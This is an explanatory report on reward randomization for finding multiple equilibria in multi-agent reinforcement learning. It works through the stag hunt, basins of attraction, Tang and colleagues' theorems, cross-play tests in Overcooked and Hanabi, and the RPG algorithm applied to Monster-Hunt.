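# Reward randomization and the discovery of multiple equilibria in multi-agent games

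## Games with several equilibria, and how agents learn to play them

Reward randomization is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning for finding different stable ways of playing the same game. In this branch of machine learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The researcher randomly alters the game's rewards many times, trains a new set of agents on each altered version, and tests those agents in the original game. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique for games in which standard training kept settling on one outcome, even though another stable outcome would have given every player a higher reward.

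A game can have more than one stable outcome, and the rules alone may not determine which one the players reach. This problem is older than machine learning. Two very small games are enough to introduce the ideas the rest of the subject depends on.

### The stag hunt

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff matrix can describe a game with two players and a few actions each. Its rows are one player's actions, its columns are the other's, and each cell gives both players' payoffs.

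The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, and a hare runs past. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) argued that social philosophers had neglected this game in favour of the Prisoner's Dilemma and should make it a focus of social contract theory. Rousseau gave no payoffs, so the ones below are among those Tang and colleagues used in their experiments, with hunter A's payoff first in each cell.

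| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | −5, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, −5 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If both hunters go for the stag, either one would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to hare. If both chase hares, either one would drop from 1 to −5 by switching to stag. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The other two outcomes are not, because each hunter would gain by switching. The lone stag hunter would go from −5 to 1, and the lone hare hunter from 3 to 4. Game theorists call the two equilibria "pure" because each player takes a single action with certainty.

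In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives something up whatever the other player does, but a stag hunter who is sure the other hunter will cooperate gives up nothing. According to Skyrms, the obstacle to cooperation in the stag hunt is the risk that the other hunter will not cooperate, and overcoming it takes some trust.

Two terms from the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten describe this tension, and Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) applied them to learning agents in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one with the highest payoff for every player, here stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5 on average and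 hunting hare earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so hare is risk-dominant.

If A believes that B will hunt stag with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) from stag and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from hare. These are equal at *p* = 6/7, so A should hunt stag only if at least 86 per cent sure that B will too. In a third equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 6/7. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such equilibria aside because the slightest shift in belief pushes both players toward one of the pure ones. Much depends on the payoff for hunting stag alone. If it were 0.5 instead of −5, stag would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and most of the game's difficulty would disappear.

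### Conventions

Players in a stag hunt prefer the same equilibrium, but some games have no shared favorite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an example in which two people want to meet for dinner and must each choose between two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's, which they like equally. If they choose the same one, each gets 1; otherwise, each gets 0. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance distinguishes the two.

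In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis built an account of convention on problems of this kind. He defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform and wants them to, and some alternative would have worked if people had followed that instead. Driving on the right is the usual example. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the convention, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, although critics have attacked almost every clause of it.

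That is too much to require of a trained program, and researchers who work with learning agents use the word "convention" more loosely. They mean one of several workable ways to coordinate, which succeeds only if all the players follow it. This definition still describes the agents' behavior from outside, since they do not store their conventions as explicit rules.

Not every equilibrium is a convention. Hunting hare together is stable, although neither hunter relies on the other. It isn't a convention under Lewis's definition, which requires each player to prefer that the others conform. A hare hunter in the matrix above has no such preference, because they get 3 if their partner hunts stag and only 1 if their partner also hunts hare. The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with a version of this point.

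Having several equilibria matters less in games where players can safely follow different ones. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss: each player can follow a different equilibrium and neither loses by it. A program for chess or two-player poker therefore needs to find only one. But in the dinner game, if one player follows the Luigi's equilibrium and the other follows the Fabio's equilibrium, both eat alone. In the stag hunt, the same kind of mismatch leaves one hunter with 9 points fewer than a joint hunt would give.

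### How agents learn to play

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that the agent collects more reward.

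Policy gradient is a learning method that adjusts a policy in small steps to increase its expected reward. The agent plays a batch of games, and the training program uses the results to estimate how a slight change in each of the policy's weights would affect that reward. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions estimated to increase the reward, and repeats the process.

The stag hunt is small enough to follow by hand. In Tang and colleagues' setup, a policy is a single number θ, the probability of hunting stag. Each step replaces θ with θ + α∇, where ∇ is the slope of expected reward with respect to θ and α is the learning rate, which scales the step. If both hunters start at θ = 0.5, stag earns −0.5 on average and hare earns 2, so the slope is −2.5, and with α = 0.01 each hunter's θ falls to 0.475. Each now faces a partner who is less likely to hunt stag, so the slope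 steepens to about −2.7 and the next step is larger. Both end up hunting hare, although each step raised the expected reward of the hunter who took it, given the other's policy at the time. The stag equilibrium has a smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it) than the hare equilibrium.

The starting point of a training run is partly random. Training uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights and to sample the agent's actions, and a computer generates these numbers from a starting value called the random seed. Two runs of the same code with different seeds start from different policies, experience different sequences of play, and can end at different equilibria.

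A learner also needs someone to play with, and the partner easiest to find is itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In cooperative games, it usually means that one training process controls the whole team and improves all its members together. The term is also used in evaluation, where an agent's self-play score is what it earns with the partner it trained with.

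Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, all competitive games in which an opponent's mistakes help the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two toy games to show why a human's mistakes do damage when the game is cooperative. In both games, the program chooses its moves as if the human will play perfectly. In the competitive game, it would get 3 points against perfect play, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, it aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but the human makes a wrong move and both get 1, the lowest possible score. Such mistakes do the most damage when the program has not been prepared for them.

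### From one move to many

Few interesting activities end after one simultaneous choice. A Markov game extends the matrix game by adding a state, which describes the current situation, and many steps. At each step every agent observes all or part of the state and picks an action. The state and the agents' actions together determine the rewards and the probabilities of each possible next state; earlier history has no further influence, and this is the property that the name "Markov" refers to. Agent *i* tries to maximize its expected total reward,

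*U*ᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*ᵢ,ₜ ],

where *r*ᵢ,ₜ is its reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A game like the stag hunt matrix is the special case with one state and one step.

The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to multi-step games, with policies in place of single actions, but the equilibria are much harder to find because nobody can check every pair of policies the way one can check the four cells of a matrix. The extra steps also let an agent watch what its partner does early on and respond to it later. Tang and colleagues note that this kind of adaptation is impossible in a one-shot game, where the agent must act before it has any evidence about the other player.

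### Playing with a stranger

A self-play score cannot show whether an agent has learned something general or a private arrangement with its partner. Pairing agents from separate training runs can, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, gave this test the name cross-play. Suppose that the two diners have a third restaurant to choose from, and that three runs of self-play settle on three different restaurants. The returns, meaning the total reward each pair collects for each player, look like this:

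| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run 1 (Luigi's) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent from run 2 (Fabio's) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run 3 (the third restaurant) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal are perfect, but every cross-play pair off the diagonal fails. Hu and colleagues use cross-play as an easily measured proxy for zero-shot coordination, in which an agent must coordinate at first meeting with a human or agent it has never trained with. They reason that agents that cannot coordinate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to coordinate with anyone else. Most research on this problem has used two games.

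The first is Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game that Carroll and colleagues turned into a research environment. Two cooks share a score and a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area, for which both receive a reward of 20. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Carroll and colleagues built five kitchens that pose different coordination problems. In Cramped Room the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Forced Coordination neither can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit the efficient plan, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents by self-play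 in Counter Circuit and measured an average return of 163 with their own partners and 59 in cross-play. Incompatible conventions could explain such a gap, but so could agents meeting situations that never arose in their own training, and the two can't be told apart from the scores alone. The game remains a standard test, and *NestRL* (2026) uses kitchens with three or six recipes, so that the cooks also have to settle which dish they are making.

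Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which each player sees everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour contains three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, scoring a point per card for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint tells a teammate which of their cards have a particular colour or rank, and uses one of the team's eight information tokens. Discarding a card gives a token back. Playing a card adds it to its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Losing all three lives ends the game with a score of zero under the published rules, though many researchers have let the team keep its points.

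Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore use conventions that let a hint mean more than its literal content. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Hanabi is still used to test such coordination, for instance in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025).

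A training run in a game like these ends at one outcome and doesn't reveal what other equilibria the game has. Tang and colleagues complain that researchers had worked hard on getting algorithms to converge to an equilibrium but had largely ignored which one. They expected two benefits from finding more equilibria: some give far higher rewards than others, and an agent that knows several can work out which one an unfamiliar player is using and respond accordingly. This raises the questions of how to find the equilibria that training misses and how useful it is to know them.

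## Why learning misses the stag equilibrium, and why random payoffs find it

The stag hunt is simple enough that one can work out in advance which equilibrium two learning hunters will reach. Tang and colleagues' Theorem 1 puts an upper limit on how often ordinary policy gradient can find the stag equilibrium when hunting stag alone is heavily penalized. Their Theorem 2 shows that training on randomly chosen payoffs finds it within a few attempts, however large that penalty is in the original game.

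### The threshold

In a stag hunt, each hunter gets *a* if both hunt stag and *d* if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets *b* and the lone stag hunter gets *c*. Any stag hunt has *a* > *b* ≥ *d* > *c*, and the earlier matrix has *a* = 4, *b* = 3, *c* = −5 and *d* = 1.

Suppose that a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability θ. Hunting stag then earns *a*θ + *c*(1 − θ) on average, and hunting hare earns *b*θ + *d*(1 − θ). The gradient, or slope of expected reward, is the difference between the two:

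gradient = *a*θ + *c*(1 − θ) − *b*θ − *d*(1 − θ) = (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*)θ + *c* − *d*.

With the payoffs above, this is 7θ − 6, which gives the slope of −2.5 found earlier for θ = 0.5. The formula does not include the hunter's own probability of hunting stag, so whether the hunter learns to hunt stag more or less often depends only on how often its partner currently hunts stag.

The gradient is zero when θ equals

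θ* = (*d* − *c*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)).

A hunter moves toward stag when the partner's probability of hunting stag is above this threshold, and toward hare when it is below. Each difference in the formula is the number of points a hunter loses by choosing wrongly. Choosing hare when the partner hunts stag loses *a* − *b*, here 1 point, and choosing stag when the partner hunts hare loses *d* − *c*, here 6 points. The threshold is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, or 6/7.

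The threshold does not depend on how much better the stag equilibrium is than the hare equilibrium. If *a* were 104 and *b* were 103, the payoff for hunting stag together would be 104 times the payoff for hunting hare together, and the threshold would still be 6/7. Learning responds to the gain a player gets by changing its own action while its partner's action stays the same, but the large gain here comes only if both players change together.

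This threshold is also the belief at which a hunter becomes willing to hunt stag. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, hunters revise that belief after each round. The pair ends up hunting stag if both beliefs start above the threshold, and hare if both start below it. Hare is risk-dominant when θ* is above one half. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, recall that when players occasionally choose at random, long-run play usually favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

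### Theorem 1

Tang and colleagues write *a* − *b* = ε(*d* − *c*), with ε between 0 and 1. A small ε means that hunting stag alone costs far more than missing a joint hunt. The threshold then becomes 1/(1 + ε). They assume that each hunter's starting probability of hunting stag is a random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under that assumption, policy gradient reaches the stag equilibrium with probability at most

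1 − θ*² = (2ε + ε²)/(1 + ε)².

If both hunters start with a probability of hunting stag below θ*, each faces a partner below the threshold, so both gradients are negative and both probabilities fall. They remain below θ*, so they keep falling until neither hunter hunts stag at all. If the starting probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, both lie below θ* with probability θ*². All those starts lead to hare, so the probability of reaching stag is at most 1 − θ*².

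With *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, the bound is about 27 per cent when *c* is −5. It drops to 8.9 per cent when *c* is −20, 3.8 per cent at −50 and 2.0 per cent at −100.

### The exact basin of attraction

The actual chance of reaching the stag equilibrium is much lower than this upper bound. Theorem 1 counts every start with at least one hunter above the threshold as a possible success, but many of those starts also lead to hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer observed that when one hunter starts above the threshold and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. For exact gradient ascent, in which both hunters update simultaneously using the true gradient, the outcome is easy to calculate. The calculation below is original to this report.

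With *k* = *a* + *d* − *b* − *c*, which is 7 in the main example, the first hunter's gradient is *k*(θ₂ − θ*) and the second's is *k*(θ₁ − θ*). Each update adds the learning rate α times the gradient. Adding the two updates shows that the distance between θ₁ + θ₂ and 2θ* is multiplied by 1 + α*k* at every step. Subtracting them shows that the gap between θ₁ and θ₂ is multiplied by 1 − α*k*. If the steps are small, θ₁ and θ₂ move closer together while their sum moves away from 2θ*, on whichever side it began.

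The starting value of θ₁ + θ₂ therefore determines the outcome. If it is greater than 2θ*, both θ₁ and θ₂ eventually rise above θ*, and the hunters end up hunting stag every time. If it is smaller, both eventually fall below θ*, and the hunters end up hunting hare every time. The limits at 0 and 1 don't change this result, because neither value is pushed against a limit while the two are on opposite sides of θ*.

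Two hunters might start with probabilities 0.95 and 0.70 of hunting stag, with *c* = −5 and α = 0.01. Their total is 1.65, which is below 2θ* ≈ 1.71. The first hunter's gradient is −1.1 because the second is below the threshold θ* = 6/7, while the second's is +0.65 because the first is above it. The first hunter's probability therefore falls faster than the second's rises, and after ten steps both are below 6/7 and moving toward hare. If the second hunter had started at 0.80, the first hunter's gradient would have been only −0.4, the total would have grown, and both would have ended up hunting stag.

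The possible starts form a square, with one hunter's probability along each side. When θ* is at least one half, the starts that lead to stag form a right-angled triangle in the top corner, with two short sides of length 2(1 − θ*). The triangle's area is 2(1 − θ*)², which is also the chance that a random start leads to stag. The table compares this chance with the bound from Theorem 1. Its last column gives the number of independent training runs needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one finds stag.

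| Payoff for hunting stag alone | Threshold θ* | Bound from Theorem 1 | Exact chance of reaching stag | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% | 72 |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% | 724 |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.074% | 4,049 |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.019% | 15,583 |

The ratio between the two percentages grows because the exact chance shrinks faster than the bound. For small ε, the bound is close to 2ε and the exact chance is close to 2ε². Making the penalty for hunting the stag alone ten times as large divides the bound by about ten and the exact chance by about a hundred.

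*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) analyses gradient ascent in every game with two players and two actions. In some of these games, including some zero-sum ones, the players' strategies cycle forever, although their average payoffs still approach those of a Nash equilibrium. This can't happen in games that look the same to both players, such as the stag hunt, where learning always converges to an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, that equilibrium is either hare or stag, except for a vanishingly small set of starting points on the boundary between the two.

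### Other learning rules, other basins

The triangle applies to one idealized learning rule, and the boundary lies elsewhere under a different rule. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, computed the basins for replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which an action becomes more common in proportion to how far it outperforms the average. In their stag hunt, with *a* = 5, *b* = 4, *c* = 0 and *d* = 2, and so θ* = 2/3, 26.4 per cent of starts led to stag. For the same game, the formula for gradient ascent gives 22.2 per cent, and Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 56 per cent.

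The replicator basin is slightly larger because probabilities near 0 or 1 change slowly under that rule. A hunter who begins almost certain to hunt stag stays near that point for a while, which gives a doubtful partner time to shift toward stag. Neural network policies also change slowly near certainty, because of the function that usually converts their outputs into probabilities. The 4.1 per cent in the table is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, not a forecast for any particular training program.

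Measured basins have a similar size when the game is mild. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started pairs of hunters from each point of a 21-by-21 grid and trained them by ordinary policy gradient. In their version of the game, 27.0 per cent of the starts led to cooperation. The figure rose to 42.6 per cent with an update that also accounts for how an agent's policy will affect its partner's future learning. The starts that changed outcome all went from hare to stag, and they lay along the original boundary between the basins, where a small push early in training is enough to change the result.

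The paper responds to a gap in earlier theory, which had proved that policy gradient converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. This guarantee applies to both the stag and hare equilibria, so it doesn't show which one a given run will reach.

Peysakhovich and Lerer saw the effect of the lone hunter's payoff in training too. They set the payoff to 2 for hunting stag together and to 1 for hunting hare whatever the partner did, and varied the payoff for hunting stag alone. Selfish policy-gradient agents did poorly when that payoff was low, but giving even one agent a share in its partner's reward helped.

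### Training runs in the matrix game

Tang and colleagues ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update moves the policy, on their own matrix games. They kept *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1, varied *c*, and used ten random seeds. The agents settled on hare when hunting the stag alone carried a large penalty, as expected from Theorem 1.

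Ten seeds are enough to show that ordinary training has a problem here, but too few to measure the size of the basin. If the true chance of success were 4.1 per cent, all ten runs would fail about two times in three.

The runs also start from different policies than the theorem assumes. A newly initialized network usually gives its available actions roughly equal probabilities, so each hunter in a PPO pair would normally start with a probability of hunting stag near 0.5. The two probabilities add up to about 1, far short of the 1.71 needed when *c* is −5. The theorem's random starts include hunters who are already nearly certain to hunt stag, which ordinary initialization hardly ever produces. In this respect, even the exact percentages in the table overstate ordinary training's chance of reaching the stag equilibrium, and running it again with more seeds may not help at all.

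Restarts are a poor remedy even with the theorem's random starts. Tang and colleagues point out that the number of restarts needed for a given chance of success grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Calculating the basin exactly gives each restart a chance of success near 2ε², so the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε².

### Theorem 2: changing the game instead of the start

In reward randomization for the matrix game, the researcher draws four new payoffs independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and uses the same four for both hunters. The hunters learn by policy gradient in this new game, from random starting points. The researcher then has the trained pair play the original stag hunt and records how much they earn. After *N* rounds, the researcher keeps the pair that earned the most.

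By Theorem 2, the chance that none of the *N* pairs hunts stag together is at most 0.6^*N*, which is about 0.6 per cent after ten draws of random payoffs. This bound does not depend on the original game's payoffs, so it is the same whether a lone stag hunter loses 5 points or 100.

A single lucky draw shows why. Suppose the new payoffs are *a* = 0.2, *b* = −0.6, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = −0.1. Stag now beats hare by 0.8 if the partner hunts stag and by 0.6 if the partner hunts hare. Hunting stag is no longer risky, so the hunters learn to do it from any starting point. When they return to the original game, they are already at its better equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching alone, and they never had to cross the region where hunting stag loses points.

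Random payoffs help because the stag equilibrium is hard to reach by gradual learning in the original game, but once both hunters are there, neither gains by switching alone. The random payoffs therefore only have to get the hunters to that equilibrium, since the original payoffs are enough to keep them there.

### Checking the 0.6

One can check the failure rate by sorting the random games into types. This calculation is also original, and its result differs slightly from the published one.

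The only comparisons that matter are whether *a* is greater than *b*, which determines the better reply to a stag hunter, and whether *c* is greater than *d*, which determines the better reply to a hare hunter. The four payoffs are drawn independently from the same range, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and neither affects the other. The four combinations of results are therefore equally likely.

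| Type of game | Payoffs | Share of draws | Chance that both learn stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag is always better | *a* > *b*, *c* > *d* | 1/4 | 1 |
| Hare is always better | *a* < *b*, *c* < *d* | 1/4 | 0 |
| Coordination: matching is better | *a* > *b*, *c* < *d* | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Anti-coordination: differing is better | *a* < *b*, *c* > *d* | 1/4 | 0 |

The first two rows are self-evident. In the coordination games, some draws favour stag and others favour hare. Swapping the names of the two actions turns one kind of draw into the other without changing the probability, so stag and hare each win half the time overall.

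In the anti-coordination games, each hunter does best by doing the opposite of the other. The gap between the hunters grows with each step until one hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

Adding up the rows gives a success rate of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 per draw. The chance of missing stag in *N* draws is therefore (5/8)^*N*, or 0.625^*N*, which is higher than the published 0.6^*N*. After ten draws, the chance is 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent using the published formula.

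The difference comes from the anti-coordination games, which the published proof does not account for. The chance that at least one hunter's starting gradient is negative is 0.591, which rounds to the published 0.6. But two positive starting gradients, which move both hunters toward stag at first, guarantee that they end up hunting it together only in the first and third types of game.

For a counterexample, let *a* = *d* = −0.5 and *b* = *c* = 0.5. Each hunter's gradient is then 1 − 2θ, where θ is the other hunter's probability of hunting stag. Hunters who start at 0.4 and 0.2 have gradients of +0.6 and +0.2, so both begin by hunting stag more often. The first hunter soon passes 0.5, which makes the second hunter's gradient negative. The second then returns to hunting hare, while the first keeps moving toward always hunting stag.

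The mistake matters little, because failure still becomes exponentially less likely as *N* grows. Seven draws give a 95 per cent chance of finding stag, rather than the six implied by the published figure. For the same chance, ordinary training from random starts would need 72 runs when *c* is −5 and more than 15,000 when it is −100.

Sorting the games by type also shows that the result holds under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. Any continuous distribution gives 3/8, not just the uniform one from −1 to 1, provided that the four payoffs are drawn from it independently. The starting points don't have to be random either. If every hunter started at exactly 0.5, ordinary training in the original game would fail every time, while random payoffs would still succeed in 3/8 of draws, which are all those in which stag is always better and half of the coordination games. This comparison probably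 matters most in practice, given how networks are usually initialized.

The argument assumes that the trained hunters choose stag with certainty, but neural networks rarely do. If the researcher goes on training the pair in the original game, as the full algorithm does, a small amount of leftover randomness can undo the discovery. With *c* = −100, the two hunters' probabilities of choosing stag must add up to more than about 1.98 for them to keep hunting stag. If each hunts stag 98 per cent of the time, the sum is only 1.96, and exact gradient ascent would take them all the way back to hare. With *c* = −5, the same pair would continue to hunt stag.

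### Why the guarantee stops at small games

The success rate of 3/8 is less impressive than it looks, because a two-player, two-action game has only four pure outcomes. Training on random payoffs ends with both hunters choosing stag in 3/8 of draws and both choosing hare in another 3/8. The two outcomes in which they choose differently occur in 1/8 of draws each. Someone who picked an outcome at random would land on the joint stag hunt a quarter of the time, and could then check its payoff in the original game. Nobody needs an algorithm to find the stag equilibrium in a game this small, since it can be read off the matrix.

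The theorem still helps explain why random payoffs work. It shows that stag is hard to find because of the path learning takes under the original payoffs, and that learning can reach it more easily under other payoffs. But it doesn't show how often random payoffs will lead to a particular equilibrium when there are thousands or millions of possible outcomes, and Tang and colleagues prove no comparable result for large games.

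The basins are much less well understood when players have more than two strategies. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that a strategy that no equilibrium uses can then still affect the size of each basin. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test, calculated from the payoffs alone, that can certify in advance that a particular starting point will lead to a particular equilibrium. In coordination games with two actions, the test identifies the whole basin.

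As the number of actions grows, the test identifies a smaller share of the starts that lead to the target equilibrium. Hirota generated 100 random games of each size, picked one equilibrium in each as the target, and tried 2,000 starts per game. With six actions per player, about 57 per cent of the starts led to the target, but even the most generous version of the test could certify only 0.7 per cent. The share of starts with no clear destination by the end of the simulation rose from zero with two actions to 30.2 per cent with six. Some of those may have been cycling, and others may just have been slow to settle.

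In games that unfold over many steps, researchers can no longer draw the basins and have to infer them from the scores of finished runs. Shcherbinin and colleagues faced this problem when they moved from the matrix game to the Forced Coordination kitchen in Overcooked, where they trained 25 pairs with each of five learning rules. The median score was zero under every rule, but one pair under one rule reached 117. This result suggests that a better outcome exists and is hard to reach, but it gives little idea of how the successful start differed from the rest.

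Random payoffs could quickly become less effective as the number of games grows. Suppose two agents face ten separate stag hunts, each with its own starting points, and the researcher draws new payoffs for each game. The agents would learn to hunt stag in all ten with probability (3/8)¹⁰, or about once in 18,000 draws. Ordinary training would do far worse, but 18,000 training runs would still be impractical.

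Now suppose that the researcher draws only four payoffs and uses them in all ten hunts. A quarter of draws make stag the better choice whatever the partner does, and each of those draws leads the agents to hunt stag in all ten hunts. The success rate is then at least one in four, however many hunts there are. There are fewer random numbers, but each one now changes the agents' behavior in many situations. This only works because the ten hunts have something in common that a single payoff can reward. In a larger game, the result depends heavily on which features of play the researcher chooses to reward at random, and the matrix theory does not show how to choose them.

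## Reward randomization in larger games: the algorithm and what it found

Tang and colleagues extended the method to games of many steps with an algorithm they call Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient (RPG). It randomizes only a few numbers per game, each of which affects the reward throughout play, so it avoids drawing separate payoffs for every situation. (Rational Policy Gradient, the subject of *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), has the same initials but is a different method.)

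The researchers tested RPG on three games, each with a profitable but risky way to cooperate and a safer way to play alone. The algorithm is easiest to follow in Monster-Hunt, the simplest of the three.

### Rewards built from events

In Monster-Hunt, two agents share a five-by-five grid with a monster and two apples. At each step, an agent moves one square or stays put, and the monster moves one square toward the closer agent. Under the rules Tang, Yu and colleagues published with their code, both agents gain 5 points if they meet the monster together. An agent loses 2 points for meeting the monster alone and gains 2 for eating an apple. The monster or apple then reappears on a random square.

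There are about 3.2 million ways to place these five pieces on different squares. If a reward function assigned each arrangement its own random number, the reward would be mostly noise and the agents would learn nothing that looked like a strategy. The ten separate stag hunts had the same problem on a far smaller scale.

RPG therefore writes the reward as a weighted sum of a few kinds of event:

*r* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *w*₃φ₃.

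Here the feature φ₁ is 1 if the agents have just caught the monster together and 0 otherwise. The features φ₂ and φ₃ are defined in the same way for eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. The numbers *w* are the feature weights, which are 5, 2 and −2 in the original game. Changing them gives a different game on the same grid with the same movements. With weights of 4, −1 and 3, for instance, agents are penalized for eating apples and rewarded for meeting the monster, whether alone or together.

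### The algorithm

The researcher first draws a set of random weight vectors and trains a new pair of agents on each, using ordinary policy gradient. Different pairs never interact, so the runs can happen in parallel.

Every trained pair then plays the original game, with the original weights, so the researcher can compare their scores. Training rewards aren't comparable because each pair earned them on a different scale. A pair trained with joint catches worth 10 points could collect twice as much as a pair trained with catches worth 5, without playing any better. The researcher picks the pair with the highest score in the original game and keeps the others as a collection of strategies.

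The chosen pair then continues training in the original game. This last step, called fine-tuning, is necessary because a policy pair from an altered game may not be an equilibrium of the original. For example, if random payoffs had rewarded two hunters for doing different things, each would gain by switching once the usual stag hunt payoffs returned.

A short calculation shows when an equilibrium survives the change of weights. Let *N*ᵢ(π₁, π₂) be the list of how often, on average, player *i* experiences each event when the two agents follow policies π₁ and π₂, with later events discounted in the usual way. Player *i*'s expected total reward is then the weighted sum *w* · *N*ᵢ(π₁, π₂). The pair is an equilibrium under weights *w* if

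*w* · *N*₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ *w* · *N*₁(π′, π₂) for every alternative policy π′,

and if the matching condition holds for player 2. The policies fix the event counts, so for a given pair each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the weights. Together they mark out a cone in the space of weights: if a pair is an equilibrium under two sets of weights, it is also one under any average of the two, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing.

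RPG can find a good equilibrium most easily when that equilibrium's cone contains both the original weights and some other weights under which learning reaches it from most starting points. The matrix game has this property because its four payoffs act as weights on four events, and the cone for hunting stag together includes every draw of those weights in which stag is always the better choice.

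If the original weights lie outside the cone, the pair will change its behavior during fine-tuning. It may settle at a nearby equilibrium that is still better than the usual one, but the algorithm does not guarantee this, and the pair may fall back to the usual one.

PPO, the policy-gradient method in these experiments, trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value estimator or critic. The critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward, and PPO reinforces actions whose results beat the prediction. A critic trained under altered weights makes the wrong predictions when fine-tuning begins in the original game. If it predicts about 10 points for an episode that now brings 50, almost every action beats the prediction, including the bad ones, and the first updates could ruin the policy that the search found. Tang and colleagues therefore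 freeze the policy and train only the critic on the original rewards until its predictions are usable again, then resume training the policy.

### Monster-Hunt

The safe equilibrium in Monster-Hunt is for each agent to eat apples and avoid the monster. If an agent's partner is on the same square with probability *q* when the monster arrives, the agent gains 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2 points on average, which is positive only if *q* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Two agents moving at random over 25 squares share a square about 4 per cent of the time. At that rate, an agent loses about 1.7 points on average when it meets the monster, so both agents learn to avoid it long before they have had much chance to learn to meet it together.

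Training on random weights led to two kinds of joint hunt. In one, the agents go to the same square, usually a corner, and wait there for the monster. In the other, they meet and then move toward the monster side by side. The moving hunt earns more because it takes less time. A monster that reappears at random is on average about four steps from a corner. If the hunters also approach it, the distance shrinks by two squares per step instead of one.

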